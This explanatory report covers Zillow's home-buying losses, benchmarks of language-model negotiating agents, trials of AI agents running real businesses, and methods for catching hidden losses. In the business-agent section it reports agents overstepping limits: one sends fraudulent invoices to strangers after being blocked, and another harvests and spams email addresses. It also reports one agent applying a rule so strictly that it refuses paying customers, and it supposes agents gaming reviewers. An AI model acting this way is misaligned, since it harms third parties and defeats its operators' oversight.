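| Quarter of 2021 | Homes bought | Homes sold | Unsold at the end | Average return on homes sold, before interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,856 | 1,965 | 1,422 | 5.5% |
| Second | 3,805 | 2,086 | 3,142 | 5.8% |
| Third | 9,680 | 3,032 | 9,790 | 2.4% |
| Fourth | 8,594 | 8,353 | about 10,000 | −6.2% |

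The last column lags well behind the first. Zillow had owned the homes it sold in the third quarter for an average of 74 days, and it had agreed on the price of some of them weeks before buying them. Most of the profit behind the second-quarter return of 5.8%, announced on 5 August, came from offers Zillow had made before the large add-ons. The 2% range was supposed to limit risk, but managers compared it with results from homes bought months earlier. By the time the return turned negative, Zillow owned nearly 10,000 homes and had agreed to buy thousands more. It had to complete those purchases even after it stopped making offers.

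A single per-home figure from Zillow's accounts could also be misleading. Zillow's detailed figures for the third quarter show an average gross loss of $80,771 per home sold, but also a profit of $7,081 per home after interest. The loss includes the write-down on 9,790 unsold homes, divided among the 3,032 that sold, while the profit leaves out the unsold homes, so neither figure describes a typical purchase. The write-down averaged about $31,000 per unsold home, or 7.5% of what those homes had cost.

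In the fourth quarter, Zillow (2022) reported a gross profit of $1,714 per home sold, because it had already recorded many of the losses in the previous quarter. But measured against their original cost, the homes lost an average of $24,738 each before interest. Resale prices were higher than Zillow had expected, so it wrote off a further $93 million instead of the $240 million to $265 million it had forecast.

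Revenue also did not show the losses, because a house resold at a loss still adds its full price to revenue. In the fourth quarter, the Homes division took in $3.3 billion, nearly eleven times as much as a year earlier, and lost $342 million before tax.

### The investors' lawsuit

Jaeger's case concerned what Zillow told investors between 5 August and 2 November 2021, since paying too much for houses is not in itself an offence against shareholders. In August the company had attributed its record purchases to customer demand and better pricing models, and said much of its saving on renovation, holding and selling costs would last. The complaint alleges these statements were misleading because the growth came from add-ons and the savings came from cuts that were driving contractors away.

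Zillow fought the decision to let shareholders sue as a group, but on 5 October 2026 the US Supreme Court declined to hear its challenge. On 28 October, Bishop (2026) reported in *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit* that the company would pay $212.5 million to end the case. The agreement still needed a court's approval. The settlement does not establish that the allegations are true, since companies often settle to avoid the cost and risk of a trial.

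### What caused the losses

Zillow said it could not forecast prices accurately enough. Barton told investors that returns had swung from 5.8% in the second quarter to an expected loss of 5% to 7% in the fourth, far outside what the company had thought possible. Ali Wolf, an economist at the housing data firm Zonda, was not surprised that models struggled. "COVID broke our models," Wolf said in Builder's *Zillow to Exit iBuyer Space, Shutter Zillow Offers Program*.

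Zillow could lose money on homes even while prices were rising. Suppose it expects prices to rise by 1.5% a month and they rise by only 0.5%. A home that it resells after four months will then sell for about 4% less than forecast, enough to turn an expected 2% profit into a 2% loss. Allen Parker, the finance chief, said on the Zillow call that the market was still strong but that prices were rising much more slowly.

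Parker also said that after the first quarter, the company chose to go ahead and grow while its forecasts were not keeping up with prices. This fits the former employees' account that managers raised offers to buy more homes.

By a rough estimate from the published figures, the add-ons accounted for just over half of the 12-percentage-point fall in the average return between the second and fourth quarters. Purchase costs were about 87% of the resale price in the second quarter, so add-ons averaging 7.5% would reduce the return by about 6.5 points. Slower price growth and everything else would account for the other 5.5 points or so. On these figures, either the add-ons or the other changes alone would have left Zillow within 2% of break-even, and together they produced a loss of 6%.

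This calculation depends on one former employee's estimate of the add-ons, and it assumes the add-ons applied in full to the homes Zillow sold in the fourth quarter. It also treats the add-ons and the price forecast as separate, which they may not have been. The data scientist described the add-ons as increases on top of the calculated price, with no change to the algorithms. The pricing analyst believed they represented the machine learning team's prediction of prices 60 to 90 days ahead, but could not say exactly why. If the analyst was right, the add-ons were the price forecast that failed.

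Adverse selection probably contributed too, but it is harder to measure. Zillow faced it throughout, including when it was making more than 5% on homes, so it cannot explain the whole change. It may have become worse as the market slowed, because local owners could have noticed the slowdown before Zillow's models reflected it and accepted offers based on the earlier boom. Measuring the effect would require Zillow's records of accepted and refused offers in the same cities and weeks. Records from early on, when only about 10% of offers had add-ons, would also allow a comparison between homes bought with and without add-ons.

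Repairs were also a problem, partly because of Zillow's own choices. Zillow subtracted repair costs from its final offers, so it could offer more by planning fewer repairs. The renovations manager in the south-east said that the share of homes getting almost no work rose from about 40% early in 2021 to between 50% and 60% by the summer. Another former employee understood that Zillow had cut what it paid contractors by about 20%. Consistent with these accounts, Zillow reported repair costs of $7,369 per home sold in the third quarter, down from $13,772 a year earlier.

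Some contractors stopped taking the work. One told Business Insider that Zillow paid $1.35 a foot for painting, while Redfin, another instant buyer, paid $2.25. In the south-eastern market, the number of homes awaiting repairs rose from about 700 in June to 1,000 in September. Zillow blamed a general labour shortage. The shortage was real, but Zillow was also trying to repair several times as many homes while paying less for each.

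The delays were expensive, though probably not the main cause of the loss. One employee told Business Insider that an unsold home cost about $225 a day. At that rate, a 30-day delay would cost $6,750, a little over a quarter of the average fourth-quarter loss. The holding and interest costs in Zillow's results work out to only about $61 a day for each home it sold in the third quarter, or about $1,800 for a 30-day delay. These figures understate the full effect, because delays also exposed Zillow to the slowing market for longer, and buyers may have paid less for homes in poor repair.

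### Opendoor after Zillow

Opendoor stayed in the business. By 2023, sellers on Zillow's site could request cash offers from Opendoor (Zillow, 2023), so Zillow could still serve these customers without buying their homes.

At its peak in the third quarter of 2021, Zillow completed about 745 home purchases a week, more than three times the rate at which Opendoor was signing contracts in late October 2025. Opendoor paired its goal of buying more homes with one of improving profit per home, so its management could notice if purchases rose while profit per home fell.

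Profit on completed sales is still a weak safeguard, because it leaves out homes that have not sold yet. Zillow made about $9,200 before overheads and interest on each home it sold in the third quarter of 2021, yet it closed Zillow Offers a month after that quarter ended. Opendoor made about $7,800 per home on the same basis in the third quarter of 2025, though the two companies may calculate the figure slightly differently.

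Opendoor has avoided a sudden collapse like that of Zillow Offers, but it has not shown that the business can make money. It was still making a loss in the second quarter of 2026, according to StockStory, and the twelve months in which it aims to break even have not yet begun. Zillow had less reason to wait for home buying to become profitable, because its listings and advertising division made $545 million before tax in 2021 and closing Zillow Offers removed the main threat to that profit.

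### How far the algorithm was at fault

The software did misjudge price growth. Early in 2021 it underestimated how fast prices were rising, so Zillow lost purchases but made unusually large profits on the homes it bought. Later that year its offers assumed too much growth. Managers responded to the first error within months because it immediately caused Zillow to miss its purchase target. The second error affected resale profit, which took much longer to appear.

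Whether the later mistake was an honest forecasting error depends partly on which account of the add-ons is right. If the data scientist was right, Zillow offered more than its own estimate of a home's value, so many purchases would have looked poor even if that estimate had proved accurate. If the pricing analyst was right, the purchases matched the forecast, but pressure to buy more homes may still have pushed the forecast up. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without knowing how Zillow calculated the add-ons.

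On either account, managers made the decisions that turned a pricing error into a large loss. They set the purchase target, accepted a profit range that did not cover overheads, and kept buying homes faster than they could repair and resell them. Automation made the error larger by adding money to most offers across the country, and analysts could not remove the addition from the offer for a particular home. But several of the former employees said that managers knew offers were rising and wanted them to, so their evidence does not describe software that escaped its managers' control.

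Barton presented the closure as more than a technical failure. On the November call, Barton said that Zillow could solve its operational problems and, in most markets, its forecasting problems. In Barton's view, it could not solve the problem of how much capital it would have to risk in a business that needed to be ten or twenty times larger.

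## AI agents that close deals and earn little

Zillow's managers wanted more homes, so they raised the company's offers. Language models that negotiate for a buyer or a seller can also give up too much money to close a deal, even without a target for the number of deals. In tests from 2025 and 2026, many of them closed nearly every available deal but earned far less than they could have.

The models in these tests were told to seek profit or to respect a price limit, not to maximise the number of deals. The results show that models can close many deals and still earn little without a target for deals, but they don't measure how much further such a target would reduce earnings.

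### Car options sold in the first round

*PrefBench* (Lei, 2026) tested whether language models could sell packages of optional extras for a Mercedes-Benz saloon. Each package covers eleven features, such as paint, wheels and seats, and costs the seller half its list price. The model, as seller, sees the list price, the cost and a rough profile of the buyer, including age and income, but not the most the buyer would pay. It names a price, and a simulated buyer accepts, refuses, makes a counter-offer or walks away. The seller has up to five turns.

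Lei ran the same 7,500 sales with each seller and used two simple programs as comparisons. One made mostly random offers. The other, a concession rule, opened at 2.2 times the list price and came down in steps to 1.1 times.

| Seller | Close rate | Profit per buyer approached | Profit per deal | Approximate price, as a share of list price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concession rule | 72.7% | $14,774 | $20,328 | 198% |
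| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 99.0% | $6,749 | $6,816 | 100% |
| Random offers | 57.7% | $6,572 | $11,392 | 133% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 99.9% | $5,980 | $5,988 | 94% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100.0% | $4,514 | $4,514 | 83% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, longer prompt | 99.9% | $4,143 | $4,146 | 80% |

The last column is an estimate from the benchmark's price list. It assumes that every option came up equally often and that the packages sold were typical.

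The concession rule sold to 73 out of 100 buyers and made about $1.48 million. DeepSeek V4 Flash, the highest-earning language model, sold to 99 but made about $675,000, less than half as much. That is too close to the random seller's result to call it better. The other two models earned less than the random seller.

With the standard prompt, the three models finished between 7,408 and 7,500 of their 7,500 negotiations in the first round. Kimi K2.6 sold to every buyer at its first price, so it never tested whether any of them would have paid more.

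The prompt had told the models to maximise expected profit and not to aim only for immediate acceptance, and it suggested opening with an ambitious price while several rounds remained. A longer version added that a high close rate was not enough and that a quick sale at a low price could reduce profit. With it, DeepSeek V4 Flash closed slightly more deals, but its profit fell by 39%. The longer prompt also added many other details, including that the list price was a reference retail price, so it is unclear which part lowered the offers.

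Lei also ran 100 sales with a larger model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and let it reason before each answer. It closed 99% of them, all in the first round, and averaged $5,232.

The simulated buyers make the models look worse than real buyers might. A buyer's limit starts from a base amount that averages between $6,800 and $17,200, depending on income, and the value of the options is added to it. Many of these buyers would therefore pay twice the list price, but a real customer can look up the price of leather seats and would probably refuse. A model that asked for the list price may have been applying sensible knowledge of car sales to an unusual market. That doesn't explain why two of the models sold below list price when they still had four turns left to lower their price. Lei concludes only that a model can reach agreement often and still make little profit, not that language models are bad at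 pricing in general.

### Separating agreement from surplus

*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often an agent reaches a deal separately from how much it gains when it does. Its test, TERMS-Bench, put 13 language models through 1,800 price negotiations each, half as the buyer and half as the seller. The opponent is a program with a hidden reservation price, a degree of urgency and a bargaining style. A separate language model words the opponent's messages but does not affect its prices.

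A deal is possible in 1,200 of the negotiations, because the buyer's reservation price is above the seller's. For these, the result splits into two factors:

share of the surplus = agreement rate × share of the surplus per agreement

| Agent | Agreement rate | Share per agreement | Share of the surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 0.72 | 0.69 |
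| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Fixed rule | 99.9% | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 0.36 | 0.19 |

The fixed rule moves 30% of the way towards its own limit with each new offer. It closes as many deals as any language model, but only GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, keeps a smaller share per agreement.

Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro has the highest agreement rate of the language models but one of the lowest shares of the surplus. It would gain almost nothing by closing the 0.1% of deals it misses, but matching Claude Opus 4.6's share per agreement would raise its overall share from 0.52 to 0.70. For the lamp shop, if a buyer would pay $75 for a lamp that costs $40, Doubao's share corresponds to a price of about $58 and Claude's to about $64.

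GLM-5.1 closed fewer deals than most of the models but kept the largest share of each one, so it finished almost level with Claude Opus 4.6. A firm that chose its agent by close rate would have ranked GLM-5.1 near the bottom.

The ranking barely changed when Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on 11 of the models, using price histories of real products on Amazon instead of invented prices.

In the other 600 negotiations, the buyer's limit is below the seller's, so any deal would leave at least one side worse off. Suppose a buyer can pay at most $40 and the seller needs at least $50. A buyer agent rewarded only for closing could offer $50. Twelve of the 13 models never closed such a deal, and Qwen3.6-Plus closed one. An ordinary close rate would have counted these correct refusals as failures.

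This is good evidence that the models were not trying to close at any price. But the prompt gave each agent its limit as a number and forbade it to accept anything worse, and a business often has to work out its own limit from several costs. In a commercial version of the test, the agent buys up to 50 units to resell, and

profit = units × (resale value − price − delivery cost) − overhead

Over 192 scenarios, Claude Opus 4.6 earned $68,592 and lost money on none of its deals. The fixed rule earned $48,776. GPT-4o-mini earned $19,786 because it walked away from 66% of the negotiations, about twice the usual share, and lost money on about a third of the deals it made. GPT-4o-mini had never broken its stated price limit in the main test.

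Judging agents by average margin instead of deal count also has a weakness, because the average leaves out the profit from good deals that an agent refused. In the commercial results, GPT-4o-mini's margin on closed deals was 26.6%, while a fixed rule that conceded only 1% at a time had a margin of 26.1% and earned $37,111. To include that missed profit, Zhang and colleagues compare each agent's total profit with the most it could have made. Claude Opus 4.6 missed 29% of that amount, the 30% rule missed 50%, and GPT-4o-mini missed 80%.

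Small errors add up when an agent has running costs to pay. Zhang and colleagues linked 50 purchases into one session, gave each agent $100 and charged it about $11 in running costs per purchase. Five of the seven models in this version finished with $380 to $443. Grok 4.20 averaged $110, and GPT-4o-mini went bankrupt in two of its four sessions.

### Agreeing to a loss

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, studied language models negotiating supply contracts. The buyer orders a quantity of goods for a single payment and knows more than the seller about how many it can resell. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba each negotiated against a copy of themselves, and 98.9% of the 2,160 negotiations ended in agreement.

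Liang and Xu instructed both sides to reject any contract with a negative expected profit. The models in the weakest of three tiers still agreed to contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of cases. The rate was 0.6% for the middle tier and zero for the flagship models.

In 79% of these contracts, the buyer lost money because it paid more than it could expect to earn. This mistake is easy to make. Suppose a buyer can resell goods at $60 each, and demand averages 40 units with a standard deviation of 10. It orders 40 units and values them at 40 × $60 = $2,400. But it has stock left over when demand is low and runs out when demand is high, so on average it sells only about 36 units and takes in about $2,160. If it pays $2,300, it expects to gain $100 but loses $140 on average.

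Reasoning before answering may help models avoid loss-making contracts. Of the three weakest models, the two without this ability agreed to such contracts in 36% and 20% of cases, compared with 2.9% for the one that has it. Those two were also among the oldest models in the study, so their age could be the cause instead.

The flagship models took longer to agree, averaging 3.25 rounds against 2.75 for the weakest tier. In at least one pairing, the seller that took longer earned more. GPT-5.2 earned $931 in 2.46 rounds when selling to the weaker GPT-5-mini, while GPT-5-mini earned $680 in 2.03 rounds when the roles were reversed. A fast close is a bad sign only if the terms are poor, because in the theoretical solution to this game, well-chosen offers lead to a deal after only 1.25 rounds on average.

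In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine older models trade electronics, vehicles and property on behalf of consumers and merchants. They told the seller to maximise its profit without going below the wholesale cost, and the buyer to get the lowest price within a budget. GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen models closed many deals at thin margins. GPT-4.1 balanced the number of deals and the margins better, and made 13 times as much total profit as GPT-3.5. GPT-4o-mini had the highest profit rate but completed too few sales to benefit from it.

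Some of the agents broke their instructions. Qwen2.5-7B sold below cost at a rate of 7.9% and, as a buyer, went over budget at a rate of 11.8%. For o4-mini, the rates were 0.3% and 3.0%. Both violations were most common when the buyer had little money. A language model estimated the wholesale costs, so the sellers' losses are only as realistic as those estimates.

Buyer agents with generous budgets tended to accept the seller's price once it was within budget, although they were instructed to get the lowest price possible. The average discount was nearly nine percentage points smaller with the largest budgets than with the smallest. Some buyers revealed their budget when the seller asked, then paid more than the retail price. A hard spending limit would keep an agent within its budget but wouldn't stop it from accepting the first price it could afford.

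### Newer models running a simulated shop

Developers have since replaced most of these models. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, including the more recent GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. Each model starts with 100,000 yuan and runs up to four online shops for a simulated year, trying to finish with as much money as possible. About a quarter of its potential suppliers are fraudulent. Most of the researchers work for Alibaba, whose models were among those tested.

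Fan and colleagues score a model's bargaining separately from the money it has at the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.7 was the best of the 18 models at bargaining and at avoiding fraud, but it ranked near the middle on profit. GPT-5.6 Sol finished first with about 1.43 million yuan, despite ranking sixteenth at avoiding fraud. A shop's profit also depends on choosing goods that people want, pricing them well and keeping them in stock, and a low purchase price helps little if the goods don't sell. Four of the models went bankrupt in at least one run.

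The models also learned little from experience. Fan and colleagues examined 8,647 cases in which a model reordered a product from an honest supplier it had already used. For 16 of the 18 models, prices showed no clear sign of falling with later orders.

### Why agents agree so readily

Developers train language models to help whoever they are talking to, which for a sales agent is the customer. If this training makes the model eager to please, it could concede too much. TERMS-Bench offers some support for this. Some of its simulated opponents reveal their attitude in their messages, and others reveal little. All 13 models took a smaller share of the surplus from the more revealing opponents, by between 0.01 and 0.06, even though the extra information should have helped them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that warm messages led the models to concede too much and that pressure also worked on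 them.

However, the messages have only a small effect. When Zhang and colleagues removed the opponent's messages, GPT-5's share of the surplus rose only from 0.52 to 0.56. The buyers in PrefBench never write messages, and the models named their low prices before the buyer had responded. These results weaken the explanation but don't rule it out, because a model could still have learned to open with a generous price.

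Liang and Xu reject the idea that training on human feedback makes every model favour the buyer. When models negotiated against copies of themselves, the buyer's share of the surplus averaged 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's. But these figures can't show how a model would negotiate with a tougher opponent, because if both copies concede equally readily, their concessions could cancel out.

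Another possibility is that the agents don't know how far they can push. Zhang and colleagues tested this by telling GPT-5 more about its opponent:

| What GPT-5 knew about the opponent | Share of the surplus |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond its offers | 0.56 |
| How it sets prices, its urgency and its style | 0.64 |
| All of that and its reservation price | 0.97 |

GPT-5 loses most of its surplus because it doesn't know the other side's limit. But the test that reveals the limit removes the need for planning as well as guessing, because GPT-5 then only has to name a price just inside it. Better but still uncertain estimates seem to help much less. When Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 the exact probabilities for its opponent's hidden traits, the model closed only about 1% of the gap between its own result and that of the best available strategy.

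This suggests that planning is also a weakness, and for some models the main one. GPT-4o-mini took a share of only 0.18 even when it knew its opponent's exact limit. GPT-5 did better after Zhang and colleagues used an automatic method to rewrite its instructions, rewarding it for the surplus it took and for walking away from impossible deals. Its average score rose from 0.67 to 0.78, and its agreement rate fell by about 7 percentage points. The new instructions told it to open further from the middle of the price range, because an opening near the middle often brought immediate acceptance at a mediocre price. GPT-5 could therefore follow a tougher strategy, but it had not chosen one on its own. Even with the new instructions, it closed only 38% of the gap to the best possible score.

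Nobody has yet run the same kind of comparison on PrefBench, where early agreement was most extreme. Changing one thing at a time would help separate the explanations. If the models charged much more once they knew each buyer's limit, poor estimates would be the likely cause. If they earned more when the prompt gave them a schedule of prices to follow, the problem would be planning. If they charged more when they believed the buyer was software, eagerness to please would look more important. Testing with simulated buyers who refuse to pay above list price would also help, since the models' offers might then look reasonable. A reward-seeking model might close early because it expects its grader to reward completed deals, but none of these studies tested for that.

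Measuring the effect of a deal target would require a separate experiment that uses the same model and buyers but tells the model to close as many deals as possible. The models in PrefBench already close at least 99% of their sales, so a target could add only a few more deals. It could still cost a lot of money if it led the models to cut prices that buyers would have accepted.

### Agents running real businesses

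In a negotiation test, the researchers supply the customers and the product, but an agent that runs a business has to find both. Each sale can also cost it money in advertising, stock and refunds.

The best-known trial is Project Vend, in which the AI company Anthropic and the start-up Andon Labs put Claude in charge of a small vending business in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Andon Labs had already tested models on a simulated vending machine. Anthropic considered the real one a good preliminary test of whether AI can manage and acquire economic resources.

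Andon Labs reported in *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) that its real vending agents "regularly prioritize pleasing customers over profitability". None had made a meaningful profit by then, even though staff often stepped in to help. This is the most direct evidence that eagerness to please costs an agent money, though Andon Labs also blamed weak long-term planning and poor judgement.

The Anthropic office business later improved. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Fortune (2026) that after six months it was doing so well that it had become "a bit boring". After a year, he doubted that humans could do much better. He gave no profit figures to support this, and his company promotes the idea that agents can run businesses.

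Andon Labs also signed a lease on a café in Stockholm and gave an agent named Mona a budget and full authority to run it. About two weeks after the opening, PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) described its trade enthusiastically, but the café later lost money. Two busy weeks can show that customers like a café without showing that it will cover its rent and wages.

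AI agents have done better at running simulated businesses. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. Its score is its final bank balance. As of September 2026, the leading model, GPT-6 Astra, finished with about $15,500 on average.

In December 2026, Andon Labs published a harder test with real customers. For Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three current models each had to think up and run five businesses, and the company ranked them by profit. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, gives the conditions. Each business had $1,000, a bank account, a website and 77 hours. The agents could not contact strangers to sell to them, and they had to deliver within 24 hours. All 15 businesses lost money:

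| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Claude Fable 5.2 would have won easily if Andon Labs had counted sales. The model's five businesses took in about $63 per sale and spent about $156 per sale, much of it on advertising. Same Day Funeral Programs made two sales and lost $503, the most of the five, while Tacky & Bright sold nothing and lost the least, $95.

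GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it spent little, including only $65 per business on advertising. According to Faisal, it had calculated that doing nothing would be the most profitable strategy. It also applied the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers. *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, reports Andon Labs' comment that the model's conclusion was based more on pessimism than on data. The conclusion was still correct for this test, because leaving the $1,000 in the bank would have beaten all 15 businesses.

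Ranking the models by profit avoided rewarding unprofitable sales, but 77 hours is a short time to measure profit. A new business pays for its website and advertising up front, and customers may take weeks to arrive or return. A model that sensibly invested in growth would rank below one that did nothing. Five businesses per model is also a small sample, and the totals leave out the cost of running the models.

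### Gaming a money target

Changing an agent's target from deals to money does not make it safe. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes an agent that ran a small phone app for 24 hours with instructions to grow the business as much as possible. The app went from 61 to 66 users and earned no new revenue. The agent's cash fell from $350 to $250.50, and Bottleneck Labs put the overall loss at $447.

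The company then gave each of seven models $300 and a computer, and told them to make as much money as possible. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports that none had earned anything after 72 hours. Together they had spent about $360 on purchases and $2,800 on running the models. Most chose to sleep for more than half the time. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 email addresses of job seekers from an online forum and sent them unwanted messages.

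Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked it. It then used the payment company Stripe to invoice strangers a total of $12,431 for work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices immediately.

These invoices resemble the accounts that Wells Fargo employees opened without customers' consent, except that the agent's instructions mentioned money and set no sales quota. A manager who looked only at the amount billed would have thought Qwen 3.8's business was by far the most successful of the seven. The bank balance was a better measure here because nobody had paid. But if one of the strangers had paid, a test scored on cash would have rewarded the agent for fraud.

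## Detecting the gap between deals and profit

A firm counts a deal on the day it closes but learns the profit later. The faster the firm grows, the larger the share of its deals whose profit is still unknown.

### How growth hides losses

Suppose a firm's deals double every quarter, and it learns the profit on each one two quarters after closing. If it closed 1,600 deals this quarter, it closed 800 in the last one, 400 in the one before, and so on, for a total of just under 3,200. The latest two quarters account for 2,400 of them, so about three quarters of all its deals so far have no known result. More generally, if deals grow by a factor of g each quarter and results take k quarters, then after a long run of growth

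share of deals without a result = 1 − 1/gᵏ

At 10% growth a quarter, the share is only 17%.

Now suppose the firm closed 100 deals in its first quarter and earned $300 on each deal for three quarters. It then loosened its terms to keep doubling, and has lost $200 on every deal since:

| End of quarter | Deals closed that quarter | Known profit so far | Eventual profit on all deals so far |
|---|---|---|---|
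| 3 | 400 | $30,000 | $210,000 |
| 4 | 800 | $90,000 | $50,000 |
| 5 | 1,600 | $210,000 | −$270,000 |
| 6 | 3,200 | $50,000 | −$910,000 |
| 7 | 6,400 | −$270,000 | −$2,190,000 |

Known profit peaks at the end of the fifth quarter, when the firm has already made enough bad deals to wipe it out. The running total doesn't turn negative until the end of the seventh quarter, and by then the firm is committed to a loss eight times the one it can see.

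Growth also makes percentages such as default rates look better than they are. If 8% of a lender's loans default, always six months after closing, and its lending doubles every quarter, only 25% of its loans are old enough to have defaulted, so it reports a default rate of 2%. If it stops lending, the rate rises to 8% within two quarters, though the loans are no worse than before.

Bank supervisors treat rapid growth as a reason to look more closely at a bank. The FDIC, which insures American bank deposits, set up a Growth Monitoring System to help identify banks that might need extra attention. Current US deposit-insurance rules include a "growth-adjusted" measure of how concentrated a bank's loans are.

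### Tracking profit by closing month

The usual remedy is to group deals by the month or quarter in which they closed and compare the groups at the same age. Lenders call each group a *vintage*. Experian's *Using maturation curves in early lifecycle treatment strategy, Part 2* (2009) plots the share of balances at least 90 days overdue against months since the loan began, with one line per vintage. A line that climbs more steeply than earlier ones did at the same age is a warning. In Experian's *Vintage Analysis Recent Findings*, credit card vintages from 2005 to 2008 had more late payments than older ones, and the vintage from the second quarter of 2007 was by far the worst.

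In the example above, this method would show at the end of the sixth quarter that the fourth quarter's deals had lost $200 each, while the running total was still positive. Early signs such as missed first payments could give a warning sooner. If 1.9% of July's loans are overdue after three months, compared with 1.0% of January's and 1.1% of April's at that age, the lender can investigate before July's final profit is known.

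The pattern can also help identify the cause. A fall in the market tends to hurt every vintage in the same calendar month. If only the vintages from after a change in terms do worse, the change is the likelier cause, though the firm may have begun attracting different customers at the same time.

Unfinished deals can mislead even within one vintage. Suppose a company buys 100 homes in March and has sold 60 of them by June at an average gain of $8,000. If the other 40 are unsold because they are overpriced, and eventually lose $15,000 each, an apparent profit of $480,000 will become a loss of $120,000. When calculating a vintage's profit, the company should include the unsold homes, valued at what they would sell for today. Tracking by month also can't reveal marginal deals that lose money while the vintage as a whole is profitable.

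### Forecasts, close rates and margins

A firm can also compare predicted and realised profit on only the deals it accepted. It has to save each forecast when the deal closes so that nobody can revise it later. It can then average the differences by closing month and by the terms it offered. Zillow's public accuracy check used offers that sellers had refused, which are a poor guide to accepted deals because of adverse selection.

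This comparison catches forecasts that are too optimistic, but it doesn't catch a firm that knowingly accepts bad deals. When the home-buying company raised its offers from 5% below its estimates to 2% above them, its forecasting error shrank from 2.3 points to 0.3 while its profit turned into a loss. A firm needs to look at the predicted profit as well as the error.

Close rates and margins are available sooner, often on the day of the deal. A close rate that rises while margin falls suggests that the firm is making concessions to close more deals, but it doesn't prove that the concessions reduce profit. When the lamp shop cuts its price from $80 to $70, and again from $70 to $60, its sales rise and its margin falls both times. The first cut raises its profit and the second lowers it. The useful figure is the profit per buyer approached, which is the close rate multiplied by the margin.

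*When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (Chen, 2026) gives a statistical reason for counting everyone approached, including those who buy nothing. Average order value exists only for people who buy, and a sales campaign changes who buys, so comparing buyers under two policies compares different kinds of people. Revenue per person approached, counting non-buyers as zero, avoids this problem.

Margins recorded at closing miss anything the firm has estimated wrongly or left out, including concessions such as free repairs or a year to pay.

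### Reviewing a random sample of closed deals

A reviewer can find these concessions by reading the contract and calling the customer. The reviewer recalculates the costs, looks for promises that aren't in the database, and checks that the customer agreed to the terms. The firm should choose which deals to review at random, after they close. If staff know that reviewers check only large contracts, they can move the concessions to small ones, and a reward-seeking AI agent might do the same.

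If a share p of deals has a particular fault, a random sample of n deals includes at least one with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

When 5% of deals include a hidden concession, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of containing at least one. This is true whether the firm closed 2,000 deals or 200,000, so sampling suits automated systems well. But if only one deal in 1,000 includes a hidden concession, the chance falls to 6%. Random samples are therefore poor at finding rare disasters, and a firm may want to review all its largest deals as well.

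Banks routinely review their loans, and the FDIC's *RMS Manual of Examination Policies* (2024) has a section on loan review systems and risk grading. But reviewers can judge only the information they have. The OCC's *Retail Lending* (2021), a US bank regulator's handbook, says lenders seldom receive new information about a borrower's income after making a loan. They track the loan's quality through payments, refreshed credit scores and, when necessary, new collateral valuations. At the New England bank that paid officers by volume, the loan files looked sound even as defaults rose.

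### Measuring the marginal deal

None of these methods shows what profit would have been on the old terms. A firm can find out by varying its prices or approval thresholds at random for a small share of cases:

1. Before anyone sees an application, a random number assigns 5% of cases to a looser threshold and another 5% to a comparison group that keeps the current one.
2. The firm waits until it knows the results in both groups.
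3. It adds up the total profit in each group, counting every refused application as zero.
4. It divides the difference in profit by the difference in the number of deals. The answer is the profit per added deal.

Suppose each group has 1,000 loan applications, a repaid loan earns $600 and a default costs $6,000:

| | Loans | Defaults | Total profit | Profit per loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current threshold | 500 | 15 | $201,000 | $402 |
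| Looser threshold | 600 | 27 | $181,800 | $303 |
| Added by loosening | 100 | 12 | −$19,200 | −$192 |

The loans added under the looser threshold lose $192 each on average, because 12% of them default, which is above the 9.1% at which a loan breaks even. Across all loans, the looser threshold still earns $303 per loan, and the default rate is 4.5%, about half the break-even rate. A manager who saw only these overall figures might want to loosen the threshold further.

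Real data would be noisier than this example. With 1,000 applications in each group, chance alone would typically move the difference by about $43,000, more than twice the $19,200 effect. The lender would need about 20,000 applications in each group for the effect to be twice the typical chance variation, and the looser threshold would cost it about $384,000 during the test.

A lender can do this more cheaply by approving a random selection of the applicants whose scores fall between the two thresholds. Refusing them earns nothing, so the lender only has to find out whether their loans make money. About 500 such loans would give the same precision, at an expected cost of $96,000. This works because everyone else's terms stay the same. Testing a price cut requires full comparison groups, because most of the damage may come from customers who would have bought anyway.

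Random pricing has practical problems too. Customers may compare quotes and resent the difference, and a lender has to check that the law allows it to vary approvals randomly. The result applies only to the market where the firm ran the test, so it is worth permanently keeping a small share of cases on random terms.

### Early indicators of slow results

If a test takes two years to produce a profit figure, a firm may have to decide sooner. It can try to predict the result from early signs, such as whether customers pay their first bill on time. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) describes how to combine several such signs into one prediction, called a surrogate index.

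The method needs two sets of data. Past records contain the early signs and the final outcome, and a new experiment contains the change being tested and the early signs. The firm uses the past records to learn how the signs predict the outcome, applies that formula to everyone in the experiment, and compares the average prediction with and without the change. In the simplest version,

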